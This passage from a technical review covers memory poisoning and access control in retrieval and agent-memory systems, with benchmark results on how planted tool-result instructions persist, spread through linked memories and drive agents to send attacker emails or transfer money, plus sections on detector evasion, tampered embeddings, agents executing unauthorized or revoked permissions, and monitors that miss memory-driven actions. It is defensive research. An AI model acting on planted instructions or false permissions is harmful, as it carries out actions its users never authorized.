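‖s′ − s‖₁ ≤ (2/α)(s(A) + s′(A)).

The left side adds up the changes in the scores of all records the writer does not own. *A* is the set of the writer's own records that the change touches, and *s(A)* and *s′(A)* are their total scores before and after. With α at 0.5, if those records hold 1% of the total score both before and after, the scores of everyone else's records can change by at most 4 × 2% = 8 percentage points in total. If the change touches none of the writer's records, it has no effect. The bound is loose, and it allows any change when *s(A)* and *s′(A)* add up to half or more.

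They also prove that relaxing the rule for links at all would lose this kind of guarantee, at least for filters that judge each link only by who wrote it and which of its ends are that writer's records.

### The rule compared with other defences

The comparison below uses HippoRAG 2 and 694 questions about LoCoMo conversations, with one speaker as the victim and the other as the attacker. More than half the questions need something the other speaker said. The first column of figures shows the average share of needed records in the top five without an attack. The second shows the share of questions for which at least one needed record stayed in the top five during an attack that promoted a wrong record.

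| Defence | Needed records found, no attack | Needed record kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Block everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Ignore all the other speaker's links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop selected records within one link of a suspect link | 21.0% | 54.2% |
| Drop selected records within two links of a suspect link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

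Blocking the other speaker lowers recall by 17.9 percentage points even when there is no attack. Dropping records near suspect links can be worse than doing nothing, even though the test gave the defence an exact list of the attack's links. Those links start from names in the victim's question, so the records near them include the ones the victim needs. An attacker can therefore use the defence to remove those needed records.

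The own-records rule did almost as well as deleting the attack links and repeating the search, a method that kept a needed record for 59.1% of questions in a separate run. The rule added about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per query. It lowered recall more when the other party had written half of the passages or the first passage that each question needed, but never by more than 3.2 points.

The results on Graphiti are less reassuring. With no attack, the rule reduced the share of questions for which the model's context included the right entity's community from 84.5% to 71.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, but it started at only 10.7%, so the test could not have shown a large drop.

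### What the rule leaves open

An attacker who knows the rule can still attach their own records to the names in a question. These records take score that would have gone to the victim's records and return it to the names. This weakens the search, but doesn't let the attacker choose what replaces the lost records. On the LoCoMo memory, this could remove the needed record for at most 9.7% of questions. In most of those cases, one of the attacker's records also appeared in the results, where a check on origin could catch it.

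The proof covers only PageRank, and the evidence for community grouping and mention counts comes from experiments. The limit applies to each writer separately, so one person with many accounts could exceed it unless the system can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

The memory must reliably record who wrote each link and who caused each change, including when a fact expires, and it must run a separate search for each party. Neither the proof nor the tests cover false or forbidden text in the records themselves, so the rule has to work alongside integrity and permission checks. The rule also depends on tracing links to their original source. If an agent saves a summary of a stranger's web page and the memory lists the agent as the writer, the links drawn from that page count as the agent's own.

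## How planted text resurfaces through an agent's linked memories

Links between memories can bring back planted text that the search did not select. *MemoryDojo* illustrates this with Memora, an agent memory that stores short facts and keeps the session each one came from. A search returned 12 facts, and the software then added the seven sessions linked to them. One of these sessions contained an attacker's text, which reached the model only because the session was linked to a harmless fact.

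Here the 12 facts are *S* and the seven episodes are *E(S)*. A check that covered only the facts would leave all seven episodes, including the poisoned one, in *C* \ *V*. This is indirect retrieval, in which an item that was not a seed arrives through expansion. How easily this happens depends on what a memory system stores and how much it returns with each match.

### One planted text, many later tasks

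*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems on 155 series of tasks. An agent works through each series in order, starting every task with an empty context window but keeping the same memory throughout. The tasks involve simulated office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of the series, 93 have 3 to 35 tasks each, all from a single domain. Another 31 mix all four domains and have up to 60 tasks each. The last 31 repeat the mixed series with a memory that already holds about 48 ordinary conversations.

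Each task is one session with three steps. The system searches the memory and adds the results to the user's request, the agent does the task, and the system writes a record of the session to the memory. The attacker adds text only once, to a single tool result, normally in the first task. After that, the user's requests and the tool results contain nothing hostile, so the text can influence later tasks only through memory. The attacker wants the agent to do something that will appear in the logs, such as sending a particular email, transferring ten dollars or recommending a certain hotel.

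The benchmark then measures three things:

- **Storage** is the share of runs in which the memory contains the planted text after the session in which the agent read it.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later tasks for which the memory returns the text.
- **Action** is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A language model judges whether the planted text was stored and whether it was retrieved, counting rewordings and fragments as matches. A "retrieved" text may therefore have lost part of its meaning. The model judges each item separately, so it could miss records that are harmful only in combination.

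### Memora: facts that bring their source

In *MEMORA*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that divides incoming material into segments. A language model extracts entries from each segment, and each entry contains a short label and the details to remember. The model also attaches cues, short phrases that name a topic and one aspect of it. Entries that share a cue are linked. After an initial search, a model can stop, reword the query, or follow these links to more entries.

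Each entry also leads to its episode, which the system can store as a short summary or as the raw text of the segment. Xia and colleagues tested both on the LoCoMo conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini:

| What the model received | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1,853 | 83.3% |
| Facts and episode summaries | 4,467 | 83.8% |
| Facts and raw episodes | 8,499 | 86.3% |

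Adding raw episodes to the facts raised overall accuracy by three percentage points, but facts alone did slightly better on questions that required combining several parts of a conversation, at 80.1% against 78.7%. The episodes also more than quadrupled the amount of text the model read. If a system checked only the facts, over three-quarters of that text would be unvetted.

In *MemoryDojo*, each completed session became one segment, so its episode could include everything the agent read during the task. Suppose the agent writes a packing list for Hawaii from a document that contains a planted instruction. The memory might store the harmless fact that the list exists. When the user later asks about Hawaii, the search finds this fact and retrieves its episode, including the planted instruction. As with a paragraph planted next to a common answer, the hostile text doesn't need to resemble the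 question.

### A-MEM: linked notes

A-MEM's design draws on the Zettelkasten, a card index in which each card holds one idea and refers to related cards. Each note contains the original text and a timestamp, along with keywords, tags and a description written by a language model (Xu, Mei and colleagues, *A-MEM*, 2025). When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar older notes, and the model selects which of them to link to it.

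The retrieval formula in that paper returns the *k* notes most similar to the query. The version in *MemoryDojo* also returned linked neighbours but counted them towards its limit of five notes, so a neighbour took a place that another direct match could have filled. But because each note covered a whole session, even a direct match could bring back a hostile tool result along with the part that matched the query.

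### Graphiti, Letta and Mem0

Graphiti also keeps the full text of every episode, but its search does not normally return it. According to *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracts entities and the relations between them, which the system stores as short, dated facts. The search returns these facts, along with entity names and summaries. In the benchmark, the model received only ten relation facts. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the facts returned for the query omitted it.

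This protection depends on the interface, because Graphiti also stores a link from each fact to its source episode so that software can quote the source. A developer who used these links to add episodes to the context would create the same route for planted text as in Memora. Leaving out the source may also lose some detail. On a test of long conversations, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 71.2% with Graphiti and 60.2% with the whole history. But on questions about what the assistant had said in a single session, its accuracy was 80.4% with Graphiti and 94.6% with the whole history.

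Letta developed out of *MemGPT* (2023), which imitates how an operating system moves data between a small fast memory and a large slow one. Its small memory consists of core blocks that are included in the model's context for every query. Letta then adds up to five results from past conversations and up to five from an archive. In one run, a planted email instruction entered a core block after the first session. It was still the first item in the retrieved memory before session 20, and retrieving it required no search match or link.

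Mem0 stores extracted facts without their source. In *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a language model picks out the important facts from each new exchange and compares each one with similar stored facts. It then adds the fact, updates or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. The version in the benchmark only added facts, and its search returned up to 20. The model may leave out planted text during extraction, but if it stores the text as a fact, the search can return it directly.

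### How often the text came back

The table below gives results for the 93 single-domain series, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a planted text not tuned to any memory system.

| Memory | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on (share of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 89.8% | 23% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98% | 86.2% | 24% | 20.4% |
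| Letta | 99% | 64.9% | 24% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 56.7% | 14% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33.4% | 23% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so essentially all the attacks on later tasks happened when the memory had returned the planted text.

Mem0 and Graphiti had similar final rates for different reasons. Mem0 failed to store the planted text in about four runs out of ten, but when it did store the text, it must have returned it for most later tasks. Graphiti almost always stored the text but returned it for only a third of later tasks. This low retrieval rate does not make Graphiti's selection secure, because other writers can still influence which facts it returns.

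A-MEM and Letta also differed in how the attacks were distributed across runs. The agent with A-MEM carried out the attack at least once in 45.7% of runs, and the agent with Letta in only 16.7%, although Letta's share of all later tasks affected was not much lower than A-MEM's. With Letta, the attack must therefore have recurred on many tasks in the runs where it occurred at all, which is consistent with an instruction in a core block that is given to the model every time.

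*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta, with planted emails and calendar invitations. The planted text survived storage about 98% of the time on average. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which stores successful action plans, fell below 100%, and both transform material before saving it. The agents acted on the planted text about 60% of the time, far more often than in *MemoryDojo*. Part of the difference arises because Torres and colleagues followed each planted text with a request it was meant to affect, whereas *MemoryDojo* counts every later task, even unrelated ones.

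In *MemoryDojo*, using another model to tune the text to each memory system raised the share of later tasks affected in every system. The share reached 46.3% for Letta, 44.0% for A-MEM, 29.8% for Memora, 21.0% for Mem0 and 9.3% for Graphiti. For Letta, most of the increase came after retrieval, since the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%. A-MEM's retrieval rate rose by less than four percentage points, while its action rate more than doubled.

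The action rate also depended heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the test with the same tuned texts on three other models, and Graphiti had the lowest rate with each. Letta's rate ranged from 4.9% with GPT-5.4-mini to 46.3% with GPT-5.6 Luna. With the third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the planted text for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1% of them.

### How much of it came through links

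The retrieval rates count both items that the search matched directly and items that arrived through links or as episodes. *MemoryDojo* does not report the two separately, so these figures don't show how much of Memora's 86.2% came through expansion. On many of those tasks, a stored fact may itself have contained the planted text. The case with 12 facts and seven episodes shows that planted text can arrive indirectly, but not how often it does.

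Comparing the systems can't settle this either, because they differ in more than their links. A-MEM returned up to five whole sessions, while Graphiti returned ten short facts. Even without links, A-MEM would have returned far more of the original text than Graphiti.

Many of the series were also too short to test the search properly. A-MEM stored one note per session, so its memory held only five notes when the sixth task began. The search could return five notes, so until then it could return everything in memory. The benchmark's list of series lengths implies that 413 of the 709 later tasks in the single-domain test, or 58%, came no later than sixth in their series. For all of these tasks, the search could have returned the planted note even if it was neither relevant nor linked to anything relevant.

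Memora can run with or without episodes, which makes it simple to isolate the effect of expansion. Xia and colleagues switched episodes off to measure their effect on accuracy, and the same comparison with planted text would show how many attacks depend on them. Recording whether each poisoned item arrived as a seed or through expansion would also help.

### After fifty sessions of ordinary history

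In a fuller memory, planted text competes with more entries for retrieval. To test this, the researchers ran the 31 mixed-domain series twice, once starting with an empty memory and once after about 48 ordinary conversations. They ran each series with four attacks.

| Memory | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, after history | Acted on, empty start | Acted on, after history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
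| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

All four columns give shares of later tasks. It is unclear from the paper whether these runs used the tuned text, so the figures are best compared with each other rather than with the single-domain results.

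The history hardly affected storage. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent still acted on the text around 12% of the time once it was retrieved, so their lower action rates came from the drop in retrieval. Letta changed most, from the highest action rate to zero. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta added to its core blocks and how it summarised new material. Planted text that gets into the always-visible block is very persistent, but a full block may keep it out.

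A low rate per task can add up over a long series of tasks. After the history, the agent with Memora acted on the planted text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. When its memory started empty, it did so at least once in 60.5% of runs.

The planted text also did less damage when it was less relevant to the task. In the mixed series without a history, A-MEM returned it for 82.0% of later tasks in the domain that the attack targeted and 66.0% of those in other domains. The agent acted on it in 22.3% of the tasks in the targeted domain and 3.5% of the others. An instruction about bank transfers may reach an agent that is planning a trip, but it seems to have less influence there.

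After each of these series, the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations. Despite the planted text, agents with A-MEM answered 76.9% correctly, those with Memora 75.0% and those with Graphiti 70.2%. Graphiti had returned the planted text for only 5.3% of tasks, so a memory system can recall much of the useful history while returning far less hostile text. But there were only 31 different questions, and the roughly seven-point gap between A-MEM and Graphiti amounts to about two questions.

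### Persistence and propagation

Planted text can resurface because its original entry is still in memory, or because later sessions have created further entries that contain it. In the benchmark's terms, the first is persistence and the second is propagation. Let *O* be the poisoned entries that the system created or changed when it recorded the session with the planted text, and *R* the poisoned entries it retrieves for a later task. If every entry in *R* is also in *O*, the retrieval is due to persistence alone. If no entry in *R* is in *O*, it is due to propagation alone. Otherwise, it is due to both.

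For the untuned text in the single-domain test, the retrievals divided as follows:

| Memory | Original entries only | Both | Later entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 31.7% | 8.0% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 31.1% | 6.5% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 12.7% | 5.5% |

The text spread even though the researchers excluded retrieved memories from the records of new sessions, which stopped the systems from copying old memories directly into new ones. The records still included the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. When an agent retrieved the planted instruction and sent the attacker's email, the system could therefore save the record of sending it as a new memory.

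The new memory may look more trustworthy than the original because it records something the agent did while working for the user, whereas the original came from a tool result. A filter that rejects outside sources could let the new memory through, and an agent that finds several such records may treat the behaviour as established practice. Tuning the planted text raised the share of retrievals that included later entries by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the memory system.

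A-MEM can also spread planted text without the agent acting on it. When a new note arrives, a language model reviews the most similar older notes and may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. The revised notes replace the old ones. A planted claim that a supplier has changed its bank account could enter the description of a genuine note about that supplier. The note would keep its original text and date, so it might still look like an old, reliable record.

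A check made when the older note was first written would no longer cover all its text, so a system that treats the note as part of *V* has to check it again after each rewrite. Rewriting could also change which queries find the note, since A-MEM embeds the description, keywords and tags along with the original text. *MemoryDojo* does not report how much of the propagation came from rewriting and how much from the agent's own actions.

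Memories of how to do a task can spread in a similar way. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied an agent that saves successful tasks as examples for later use. They planted false records of past successes that included unsafe steps, such as skipping tests. If the agent imitates a false record and the task appears to succeed, it saves its own version as another example. Dash and colleagues describe a further risk in Hermes, which revises its saved procedures after using them. Hermes treats steps that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions can build on a planted step.

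Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove all of the planted text. In the A-MEM runs, 39.7% of the retrievals that contained planted text included at least one later entry, which would have remained if an administrator had deleted only the originals at that point. The share was 37.6% for Memora and 18.2% for Graphiti. To remove the rest, the administrator would need to know which later entries and rewrites derived from the planted text.

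If several agents share a store, these entries may also be in another agent's memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes how an entry can move from one agent's private memory into a shared one, where a second agent retrieves it without receiving a message from the first.

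## Checks on text before it enters the context

The A-MEM runs showed that copies of a planted instruction can remain after the original entry is removed, so cleaning a store after an attack is unreliable. Keeping bad text out of the context is safer.

### Screening items as they arrive

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Some of the surveyed defences screen each new document before it enters the index. These filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, unusual embeddings, and documents that are suspiciously close to many others.

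Such filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Liu and colleagues cite one guardrail that caught every attack in a fixed test while flagging 1.5% of harmless inputs. They also cite work by Jin and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge of the system got up to about 96% of planted documents past a detector. Of the 118 papers, 108 report that their defence improves protection, but its designers almost always ran the attacks themselves.

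A screener that reads one item at a time can also miss an attack spread across several items. Suppose an attacker uses three accounts to add notes falsely saying that a supplier has changed its bank. Honest staff write the same note when a supplier does change banks, so a screener that accepts the honest note will also accept each planted one. The danger is that an agent may take the agreement between the planted notes for independent confirmation.

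This argument assumes that the attacker can add several items, that each one could pass for honest text, and that the screener checks each item in isolation. A screener that compares new items with the rest of the store is more likely to catch the attack, but several notes that agree may also be genuine confirmation. The survey reports a result by Yu and colleagues in which colluding texts got past 70.3% of audits by a group of agents.

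An attacker also benefits from planting many items. If a screener catches each planted item with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, then an average of six out of 60 get through, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. The real chance could be lower, because near-identical items would tend to pass or fail together. Screening items as they are stored also cannot show which ones a later search will return together, so only a check on the assembled context can examine that combination.

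### Labels that the writer cannot choose

A system can also label an item with facts such as who wrote it and who may read it. These labels are useful only if the item's writer cannot control them.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies this to a personal agent that talks both to its owner and to other people. Each stored item has an audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software determines the audience from the account identifiers of the email or chat service, never from the text or a model's judgement, so a planted message cannot widen its own audience. If the software cannot determine who was present, it does not store the item. The weak point is the step that matches accounts to people. If that step confuses two people, every later check will enforce the wrong label.

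Origin binding attaches an item's source at the same moment, so that a later rewrite cannot make a stranger's claim look like the owner's. A cryptographic signature is one way to do this. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) found a gap in this protection on small offline devices that receive documents in signed packages. The packages include ready-made embeddings because computing them on the device is slow. A Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages.

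The signature proves who published the package, but not that each embedding matches its text. A dishonest publisher can pair harmless text with an embedding that makes the search return it for the wrong questions. The device can recompute the embeddings to check them, but rounding differs between machines, so the obvious check accepts any embedding within some angle α of the recomputed one.

An attacker can use up that tolerance by turning a wrong passage's embedding towards the query. If the right passage lies at an angle θ_right from the query and the nearest wrong one at θ_wrong, the wrong one can take first place when

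θ_wrong − θ_right < α.

Suppose the wrong passage is 43° from the query and the right one is 40°. If the check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, it allows a shift of about 3.6°, so the wrong passage can move to 39.4° and rank above the right one.

Many real gaps are this small. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set one tolerance from the differences between two number formats for the same embedding model, and it left 98–100% of queries vulnerable to this attack. With such a tolerance, the attack lowered a small model's share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. They built a separate tampered context for each question, so a single altered package might do less damage. A receiving system can remove this weakness by storing embeddings it computes itself, but this takes the computing time that the package was meant to save.

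### Filtering before or after ranking

Permission checks can only run once a user asks a question. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission system, describes two ways to filter search results. The software can check whether the user may view each candidate document, or it can fetch the full list of documents the user may read and keep only the candidates on that list. OpenFGA places the check after retrieval and before the documents reach the model, so the check covers neighbouring material only if that material has already been added.

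Both methods are post-filters, because the search ranks everything and the software removes forbidden items afterwards. A pre-filter limits the search to permitted items before ranking. Both kinds keep out forbidden text if the labels are correct and the filter covers everything, but they can differ in how much permitted text they find.

Suppose a user is allowed to read 10% of the items in a store, and the search fetches 20 items to deliver five. If permission is unrelated to relevance, filtering by permission after the search leaves two items on average, and fewer than five in about 96% of searches. The software can fetch more candidates, but the user's best permitted match may be far down the list.

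A pre-filter avoids this problem but can interfere with search in an approximate index. An HNSW search that moves only between permitted items can lose the path to the best one. Letting the search pass through forbidden items adds work for the same number of results.

Liu compared the approaches on 10,000 generated histories of group conversations. Answering the questions required facts that the current participants were entitled to see, but similar facts about other people could also take up the five places in the context.

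| Method | Contexts with a forbidden item | Permitted evidence found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Post-filter on the top 20 | 0% | 97.2% |
| Pre-filter | 0% | 97.2% |

The pre-filter row combines results from two independently built stores, which together assembled 200,000 contexts without admitting a forbidden item. The same labels determined both which items were admitted and which counted as forbidden, as in Thornton's tests of per-hop authorization, so this result shows only that the software applied the check everywhere.

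In these tests, the permission pre-filter made the agent's memory safer and also improved recall. Without it, forbidden facts pushed permitted ones out of the top five results. On one type of question, adding eight competing facts lowered recall from 97.4% to 61.6% without the pre-filter, while recall with it stayed at 97.4%.

The tie between the two filters is weak evidence about harder cases. The tests never included more than eight competing facts, so the post-filter always had enough left from its 20 candidates. The ranking also used keywords rather than embeddings, so the tests did not measure how much a pre-filter degrades search in an approximate vector index.

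Liu and colleagues' survey gives a much worse figure for late filtering. Citing a 2026 paper by Namboothiri, it reports that the retrieve-then-filter pattern exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of "base queries", but it does not define exposure. The figure may count queries for which forbidden text was among the candidates before the filter ran, since Liu describes Namboothiri as arguing that permission checks must come before any learned component. It is hard to read as the share of queries for which the model received forbidden text, because a working post-filter removes that text first, and Liu's post-filter let no forbidden text through in 60,000 contexts. Exposure before filtering would still matter if a re-ranking model or a log handled the candidates at that stage.

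Explicit labels also work better than guesses about what a user should see. According to the survey, Budigi and Sirigiri reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries by enforcing permissions inside the database. ARBITER, a system that uses AI to filter by role, did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter.

### What a late filter can reveal

A post-filter can leak information even when it removes every forbidden item. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied databases that run a query over all the data and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. Checking and removing forbidden matches takes time, so a slower response can reveal that they exist.

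Text search engines can also leak information about hidden documents through their scores. They often score a document partly by how common the search terms are in the whole collection, so hidden documents affect the scores of visible ones.

Earlier researchers had used these signals to test whether a particular value appeared in the hidden data. Espiritu and Cash showed that an attacker who can make flexible queries can combine many such tests. They reconstructed complete hidden records from the database PostgreSQL and, in some cases, approximate text from the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

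PostgreSQL can apply the permission rule first, but then it often cannot use an index and must scan the whole table. The attacks also depend on which queries an application allows. A user who can only ask an agent questions has less control than one with direct access to the database, although an agent that writes database queries on request could give the user much of the same control.

Items filtered out before ranking can still affect the scores of the items that remain. Liu's pre-filter, for example, ranks permitted items using word statistics from everyone's items. Removing that influence would require separate statistics for each audience.

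### A genuine source with a false meaning

An item can come from the right person, be visible to the right user and still be wrong. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) studied memories that misstate what an agent is allowed to do. They use the term "authorization laundering" for cases where, without any attacker involved, an agent acts on a permission in its own memory that nobody gave or that somebody has withdrawn.

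In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent copies that category into its record of the permission. When somebody asks for $6,000 worth of refreshments, the order appears allowed.

Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers and two as executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks. The executors received the memory and a request. They carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorized requests when the writers updated structured records one step at a time, compared with 0.8% when the writers saw the whole history at once. The executors acted reasonably given the memory they received. They followed a false permission in 99.0% of trials, but after the researchers corrected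 the memory, they carried out only one of 390 unauthorized requests.

The researchers then tried filtering by source, keeping a record only if every message it cited came from someone entitled to grant permissions.

| Tasks | Unauthorized requests carried out, before and after filtering | Legitimate requests carried out, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 26.7% → 7.0% | 96.2% → 12.8% |
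| Cybersecurity | 10.5% → 10.5% | 88.4% → 88.4% |
| Finance | 45.8% → 1.2% | 98.8% → 28.0% |
| All | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |

The filter removed most false permissions in purchasing and finance, but it also deleted valid ones whose records cited a colleague as well as the approver. It changed nothing in cybersecurity. The errors there arose when an officer replaced a whole list of permissions and the writer's update failed because it was malformed or too long, which left the old list in force. The old records cited the right person, so the filter kept them.

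In an earlier test of the same filter, Cerruti and colleagues took 30 cases in which a false permission had survived and gave each to both executors. The executors carried out 58 of the 60 unauthorized actions, and none after the researchers corrected the memory. The 30 cases came from only nine distinct memory states, seven of which still contained a revoked permission. An origin check cannot catch a revoked permission, because the right person did once grant it.

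Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third update did better than the filter on both measures. Unauthorized actions fell to 4.9%, and the executors carried out 95.2% of legitimate requests. However, the writers read up to three times as much text. The benefit also depended on when the rebuild happened. In one small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when it came before them.

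The agent's own records can cause the same problem. When the researchers added a log of the agent's decisions to the history, the writers created 171 permissions that cited only those log entries, compared with four when the added entries had no content. A source filter would reject these permissions if it did not count the agent as someone who can grant them.

The tasks were synthetic, and the executors always received the entire memory. The study therefore shows what an origin check can miss, but not how often a search would retrieve the faulty records.

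### Revoked facts that stay in use

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for audits. The mark protects the agent only if the search uses it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether searches do this in five systems (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee). They stored an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it, then asked an ordinary question.

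Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with its normal expiry filter switched off both returned the revoked policy even though its revocation mark was available, and ranked it above its replacement in all nine scenarios. The agents received only the text of each policy, with no sign of which was current, and chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They never chose it when the search excluded revoked records. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the model could not tell which facts were superseded.

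Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute. They wrote the policies themselves, so other wording might produce a different order. The unsafe-action rate also depended on the prompt's instructions. It was 81.0% in the policy scenarios where the prompt contained no relevant safety rule, and 12.9% in the scenarios where the prompt prohibited the action.

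Filtering out facts marked as revoked has two further limits. Zep returns revoked facts without their status, so an application cannot filter them out. A system may also fail to record that a fact has been superseded. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, while the other three systems recorded none.

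The researchers built a guard that also withholds the older fact when two returned facts contradict each other. On Mem0, with the change supplied as ordinary text, no unsafe actions occurred in 810 trials in either configuration, compared with five and 24 when the filter relied on the mark alone. But in one configuration, the guard withheld six of 24 current records. If the guard cannot tell which fact is older, it keeps both. An earlier version guessed from the order of the search results, and on one system it withheld the current policy and raised the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%.

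Enforcing revocation also makes it more important to control who can revoke facts. If an attacker gets a true fact marked as expired, the search will hide it, as in Fei and colleagues' tests on Graphiti.

### Retrieval that leaves no trace in the log

Some monitors look for attacks in the log of an agent's tool calls. One warning sign is that the agent fetches something from memory and then sends a message. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, the agent has to fetch it before it can send anything there.

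Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested how much such a monitor can detect. The monitor flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent fetched the planted item through a logged call, but none of 57 when the surrounding software inserted the item into the context without a call. The message could still appear in the log, but nothing connected it to the memory that had caused it.

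Expansion can leave the same gap in the log even when the agent calls a search tool. The log might record the query and the 12 facts it matched, but not the seven episodes that the software added afterwards.

The warning sign is also too common to be useful on its own. Harmless tasks often involve looking up a fact and then sending it to someone, and the monitor flagged all 60 harmless sessions of this kind. Across tests of 13 models, it flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Leong also tried checking the recipient, but this check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

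The blind spot can be fixed with standard monitoring tools, which can already record retrieval by the surrounding software as a separate event. For expansion, the record should list every delivered item and the seed or link that brought it in. An investigator could then trace an action back to its source, though this would not reduce the false alarms.

### A rule for the whole pipeline

These results suggest a rule that covers both the seeds and whatever expansion adds:

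1. When the system stores anything, it labels every unit it could later deliver. This includes parent passages, sentence windows, episodes, summaries and the descriptions of names in a graph. The label records the unit's origin, who may read it and whether it is still current.
2. When the system derives a new item from others, the new item inherits the strictest label among its sources.
3. During the search, the system excludes forbidden and revoked items before ranking wherever the index allows it.
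4. After the last expansion, the system checks every item again and drops those that fail. It fills any gaps only with items that have passed, even if this leaves the context short.

For permissions, the strictest label is the overlap between the sources' audiences. If *A(s)* is the set of people who may read source *s*, the audience of an item *d* derived from several sources is

A(d) = ⋂ A(s).

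The system delivers an item only if everyone present is in the item's audience. It treats an item derived from other items as current only while all its sources are current, and as trusted only if all its sources are trusted.

Suppose an agent stores one note from a conversation with Ana, Bo and its owner, and another from a conversation with Bo, Cy and its owner. It then writes a summary of both for an audience of Bo and the owner. Later, Ana, Bo and the owner are in a group chat. A search matches the first note, and expansion adds the transcript of the first conversation and the summary. The final check admits the note and the transcript but drops the summary, because Ana was not part of the second conversation. A check on only the seed, which is the first note, would have let the summary through.

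This rule doesn't cover links that influence the ranking without entering the context, so a shared graph needs a separate safeguard for those links, such as the own-records rule.

Strict inheritance reduces recall because only people who may read every source may read the summary. If 80% of staff may read each of five sources, and these permissions are independent, only 33% may read a summary of all five. Liu also allows separate summaries for separate audiences, which keeps more text available but means writing and storing more summaries. Withholding every summary that mixes sources with different permissions would reduce recall further. In a small test of eight cases, this made the derived item unavailable every time, while strict inheritance always kept it available.

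The same principle can exclude more useful information when it is applied to where text came from, because one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted. In the purchasing tests, a similar rule blocked most legitimate requests. Storing each claim separately with its own source would exclude less, because one doubtful source would not affect claims from other sources.

The system also has to maintain the labels. It must record which items went into each summary so that it can withdraw the summary when a source is revoked. When somebody leaves a group permanently, it must remove that person from every stored audience that should no longer include them. Liu describes how to make these changes but did not test them. Xu and colleagues note that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

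The choice is hardest for an existing store, because its older items may have no reliable record of who wrote or saw them. Treating these items as private to the owner prevents leaks to other people, but until someone labels the items, it also hides facts those people are entitled to see.

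## What unvetted text does to the model, and how its influence is limited

Even a system that checks every item will sometimes pass the model text it should have kept out, because labels can be wrong and filters miss things. The amount of harm depends on what the model does with that text.

### Irrelevant text that offers an answer

Honest text can do harm too. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how easily an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

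DE(q, p) = 1 − Pr(model declines | q, p).

They then added such passages to prompts that already contained the right one. A weak distractor scored below 0.2 on this measure, and a strong one above 0.8. These are the shares of correct answers for four of the seven models:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a strong distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
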